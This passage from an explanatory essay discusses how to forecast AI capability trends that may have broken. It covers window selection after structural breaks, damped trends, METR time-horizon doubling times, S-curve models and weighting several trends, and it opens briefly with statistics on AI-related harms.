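There is also no good evidence that AI has become more harmful per use. The rate for self-driving cars was flat or falling, the estimate for chatbots and self-harm points downwards, and the estimate for deepfakes depends on how exposure is measured. Mengesha and colleagues also examined voice-clone fraud, deepfake scams and cyberattacks. They could classify only voice-clone fraud, and only by using the general population as the denominator instead of the people scammers had targeted. Nobody yet knows how many attempts there are for each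 recorded case of the kind of harm whose share has risen most clearly.

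## How should a trend that may have broken be carried forward?

A forecaster has to decide how much of the past to use. As with METR's doubling times, a long window gives a precise slope that may be out of date, and shortening the window makes the slope more current but increases its error. Forecasting makes both problems worse because any error in the slope adds to the forecast's error at every further step.

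### Windows that are too long or too short

Suppose an index has 20 monthly readings with noise of two points. It rose by one point a month until six months ago and has risen by two points a month since. A forecaster fits a straight line to the latest readings and extends it by six months. The table shows how far the forecast typically lies from the true trend.

| Readings in the window | Average error from the outdated slope | Typical error from noise | Typical total error |
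|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | −1.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 12 | −3.8 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 20 | −7.1 | 1.3 | 7.2 |

The latest seven readings lie on the new line, counting the one at the bend. Adding two older readings makes the forecast 1.5 points too low on average, but reduces the noise enough to cut the total error by 12%. Using all 20 gives about as large an error as using the latest four. If the slope never changed, however, using all 20 gives a typical error of 1.3 points, compared with 3.5 for the latest seven.

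### Why some old data can help

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that the best window often reaches back past the break. The simplest case is an average that has jumped by μ standard deviations of the noise, with n readings since the jump. If older readings make up a share s of the window, the expected squared error of the estimated average, in units of the noise variance, is

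s²μ² + (1 − s)/n

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Their sum is smallest at s = 1/(2nμ²). If there are too few old readings to reach that share, the forecaster should use all of them. With a jump of half a standard deviation and four readings since, the best share is one half, so the forecaster should add four old readings to the four new ones. This lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.19. With 16 readings since the jump, the best share is one eighth, or about two old readings. After a jump of two standard deviations, the forecaster should use practically no old readings, even with only four new ones.

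Pesaran and Timmermann prove that data from before a break should count for more when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the noise increases at the break. The last two conditions often hold for METR's time horizon.

The formula requires the size of the break, which is hard to estimate soon after it happens. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) makes this point and concludes that no fully satisfactory way of choosing the window seems to exist. The date of the break is uncertain too. In simulated series of 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, Pesaran and Timmermann's estimates put the break at the 62nd on average. Using such estimates in the formula removes its advantage. In their simulations with late breaks in the regression's coefficients, this method did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated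 break.

### Averaging over windows and discounting old data

A forecaster who doesn't trust any single window can make a forecast from each of several windows and average them. Pesaran and Timmermann tested this on the same simulated series, using every window of at least ten observations. The table compares the average with a forecast that uses only data after the estimated break. Each figure is the forecast's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error of a forecast that uses all the data.

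| Late break in the series | Only data after the estimated break | Average over all windows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Small | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Averaging across windows works better when the break is small and hard to find, and it loses little accuracy when there is no break. It does worse after a large break, because too many of the windows include outdated data. The late breaks in the simulated series were followed by 25 observations, more than most AI series have in total, so they were easier to estimate than a recent change in AI progress would be.

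A forecaster can also give old data less weight instead of dropping it at a fixed date. *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks* (Anatolyev and Kitov, 2007) gives each segment between breaks its own weight and reports smaller errors in simulations. If the trend changes often by small amounts, the best weights are close to those of exponential smoothing, which shrink by a constant percentage with age. Because AI releases are unevenly spaced, the forecaster can set the weight to halve every fixed number of days.

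Applied to the 20-reading index, averaging and discounting both give up some accuracy in the best case to avoid the worst.

| Forecast six months ahead | Typical error if the slope doubled | Typical error if it never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 7 readings | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| All 20 readings | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Average of these two forecasts | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| All 20, each weighted 20% less than the next | 4.3 | 1.8 |

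If the forecaster thinks a break is as likely as not, the average has the lowest expected squared error, 10.6. Discounting gives 10.9, the short window 12.1 and the long window 27.0.

Another option is to choose the window based on past forecasting performance. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) tests this in simulations of regressions with many predictors. A window chosen this way was nearly as accurate as the full sample when nothing changed, and it reduced the relative error by at least 0.28 when the relationship broke or drifted. A series of 20 observations has few past forecasts to judge by, so the choice of window would itself be noisy.

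### Damped trends

All these methods extend the latest slope indefinitely. A damped trend assumes instead that growth fades. If the level is now L and the slope is b, the forecast h steps ahead is

L + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) b

where φ is slightly below 1. With φ = 0.9 and a slope of two points a month, the forecast rises by 8.4 points over six months instead of 12, and it never rises by more than 18.

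Damping has a good record on ordinary data. The M4 forecasting competition of 2018 covered 100,000 series, mostly economic, financial and demographic. A standard method with an undamped linear trend had an average percentage error of 13.8%, compared with 12.7% for its damped version. A method with no trend also did better than the undamped one, with an error of 13.1%. The plain average of the three again did well, with an error of 12.6%.

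But a forecaster who uses the same φ to damp the logarithm of an exponentially growing series assumes that the series will plateau. If the time horizon is doubling every three months and φ is 0.9 per month, all forecast growth adds up to three doublings, so the forecast never exceeds eight times the present horizon.

Forecasters have also damped trends too early. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay, describes how official forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar power growth would level off, but it continued. UN forecasters made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. These are hand-picked examples, whereas the M4 average covers a broad collection of series. But AI capability may resemble solar power more than it does a typical business series.

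### One starting value, three doubling times

METR's figures show how much the choice of window matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. The forecast for that later date is 60 × 2^(346/D) minutes, where D is the doubling time in days, estimated from the chosen window.

| Doubling time | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
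| 207 days | roughly METR's original rate since 2019 | about 190 minutes |
| 131 days | models since 2023, version 1.1 | about 370 minutes |
| 89 days | models since 2024, version 1.1 | about 890 minutes |

METR later reported 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a doubling every 97 days. The forecast from the shortest window came closest, but the comparison is unfair because METR estimated the two faster rates in January 2026, using models released after the starting date. Nobody could have used those rates in February 2025. METR also revised its values in the meantime. The example still shows how sensitive the forecast is to the window, since the highest forecast was more than four times the lowest after less than a year.

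The measurement is also too imprecise to decide between the two faster rates. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the forecasts of 370 and 890 minutes but excludes the forecast of 190. Averaging the three forecasts on the logarithmic scale gives about 400 minutes, which is too low by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.8 for the slowest rate alone.

### Forecasts made in advance

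A fair test needs forecasts recorded before the result, and few exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But several forecasts of the time horizon can be partly checked.

Manifold's prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) opened when GPT-5 held the record at 2 hours 17 minutes. At one point, traders gave a 69% chance that the best 50% time horizon would stay below 12 hours and a 15% chance that it would be 16 hours or more. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, which is in the range traders thought unlikely.

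In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra recounts the forecast she made on 14 January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. After METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours the following month, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. The higher starting point explains only part of that increase, since 12 hours in February would grow to about 43 by December at the pace implied by her January median. She had also switched to a faster trend. METR's lower bound for Mythos Preview has passed her original 20th percentile, but METR's suite could not reliably measure 24 hours at that time.

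The 80% horizon, the task length that a model completes four times in five, is shorter and so easier to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median, but not the other two, with almost eight months of the year left.

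The experts' median forecast implies a doubling about every seven months from the start of the survey, close to METR's rate since 2019. Doubling every 129 days, METR's later figure for models since 2023, would have given 5.9 hours by the end of the year. In effect, the median expert extended the trend since 2019 or expected growth to slow.

Other forecasts were too high. Todd used the AECI to predict that Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about 6 hours and a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. METR measured an 80% horizon half as long as predicted, though still twice the previous record. METR gave a lower bound of 16 hours for the 50% horizon, which neither confirms nor refutes the prediction of 40.

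These results all depend on the same few models, so they are far from independent evidence about forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides broader evidence, from 421 people. Their median forecasts were almost exact for two of five benchmarks, too high for one and too low for two. They did much worse on the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, with a median forecast of $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion. Many had extended growth of two to three times a year from an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion. The correct starting value was about $6.4 billion, and revenue then grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting value, threefold growth would have given only $19.2 billion, so the error in the growth rate mattered more than the error in the starting value.

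AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two of its forecasters steepened their trends, shortening their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They cited METR's version 1.1, new models that continued the fast trend, and further analysis of the existing data.

### The S-curve hypothesis

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that a coming plateau fits METR's data about as well as continued exponential growth does. They used 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their simplest alternative is a single S-curve, which grows exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then flattens. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025.

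Their main model multiplies two components:

horizon = γ₁ · b(t) · [1 + γ₂ · r(t)]

Here b(t) is the ability of the base model at date t, r(t) is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. Both b and r follow S-curves, so progress can continue after base models level off, as long as reasoning improves. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless a new breakthrough adds another component.

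Ge and colleagues also study a simplified model that multiplies k identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. They prove that the product first grows exponentially at a rate proportional to k, then grows more slowly as each curve passes its inflection point, and stops growing after the last one. On a logarithmic scale, such a product can slow down but never speed up. In the full model, a speed-up like the one in 2024 therefore has to come from the arrival of reasoning.

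The table shows how closely each curve fits the horizons. The last column is the root mean squared error, with horizons measured in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two components, S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two components, flexible splines | 512 | 23 |
| Two components, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

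The comparison is uneven, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, so it supports S-curves less strongly than it appears to. The single S-curve minimises squared errors in minutes, the measure used in the table, whereas METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm. In minutes, a 10% error is much larger at two hours than at two minutes, so the table mostly reflects the newest AI models. The last row also shows the effect of the fitting method. Without its reasoning term, the model with two exponentials is METR's curve, so it could have come arbitrarily close to an error of 340. Its error was 2,875 because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-component models to the results on individual tasks, not to the horizons. All the errors are also measured on the data used for fitting, which tends to favour the S-curves because they have more parameters than METR's line.

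New models are a better test. A single S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 137 minutes in METR's original edition, so the fitted ceiling must be below about five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which the analysis did not include, had already reached 289 minutes on the same scale. Opus 4.6 came out the same week as the paper with a horizon of 12 hours, far above the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten uses that model to mock the forecast. Part of the gap comes from METR's change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 56%, but a ceiling raised by the same percentage would still be below eight hours. Mythos Preview then passed 16 hours, and no reasonable adjustment can reconcile that with the single curve.

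The two-component model is harder to test because it departs from METR's exponential only in July 2026, but its forecast was probably too low even before then. A horizon that started at GPT-5's 137 minutes and doubled every 196 days would reach about 7 hours in early July, or 11 hours after the same 56% adjustment. Mythos Preview had passed both values by May. This counts equally against METR's long-run exponential. Only models from the second half of 2026 can show whether growth flattened from July.

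Ge and colleagues present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. The conference version, *Position*, keeps the claim that the inflection point has passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. A forecaster still needs to give a later plateau some probability, because it could happen even though one dated curve failed.

### One interval from several trends

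To allow for a break, the forecaster can make a forecast for each plausible trend, give each a probability and combine the distributions.

Someone who knows little about the causes of progress can estimate the prior chance of a break from how long the trend has lasted. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the chance that a trend t years old will change within the next s years is s/(t + s). Counting from 2019, the essay puts the chance of a change within the next two years at 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. But the result depends on what counts as the last change. If growth sped up in October 2024, the trend was two years old in October 2026, and the chance of another change is a third within one year and 50% within two.

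Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 10 hours, and a forecaster wants a 90% interval for the best model's horizon a year later. The forecaster gives a two-thirds chance that the doubling time is still 131 days and a one-sixth chance each that it has just changed to 207 or 89 days. For each doubling time, the forecast has a typical error of 0.8 doublings, a factor of about 1.7. This is slightly less than the error that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies for one measurement.

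| Assumption | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 34 hours | 14 to 84 hours |
| 131 days | 69 hours | 28 to 172 hours |
| 89 days | 172 hours | 69 to 427 hours |
| All three, weighted | 70 hours | 22 to 247 hours |

The combined median is almost the same as for an unchanged pace, but the top of the interval is now 11 times the bottom instead of 6. The interval runs from the value with 5% of the total probability below it to the value with 5% above it. Averaging the ends of the three intervals would give the wrong answer. If the forecaster also gives a 5% chance to an immediate plateau and scales down the other probabilities to match, the lower end falls from 22 to 15 hours, while the upper end hardly moves.

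The forecaster updates the weights with Bayes' rule, multiplying each trend's prior probability by how likely the new observation is under that trend, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose a new model has a horizon of 36 hours after six months. The three trends, from slowest to fastest, imply 18, 26 and 41 hours at that date, so the observation is closest to the fastest. But because the typical error is 0.8 doublings, the probability of the fastest pace rises only from 17% to 20%, while that of an unchanged pace rises from 67% to 70% and that of the slowest falls from 17% to 10%.
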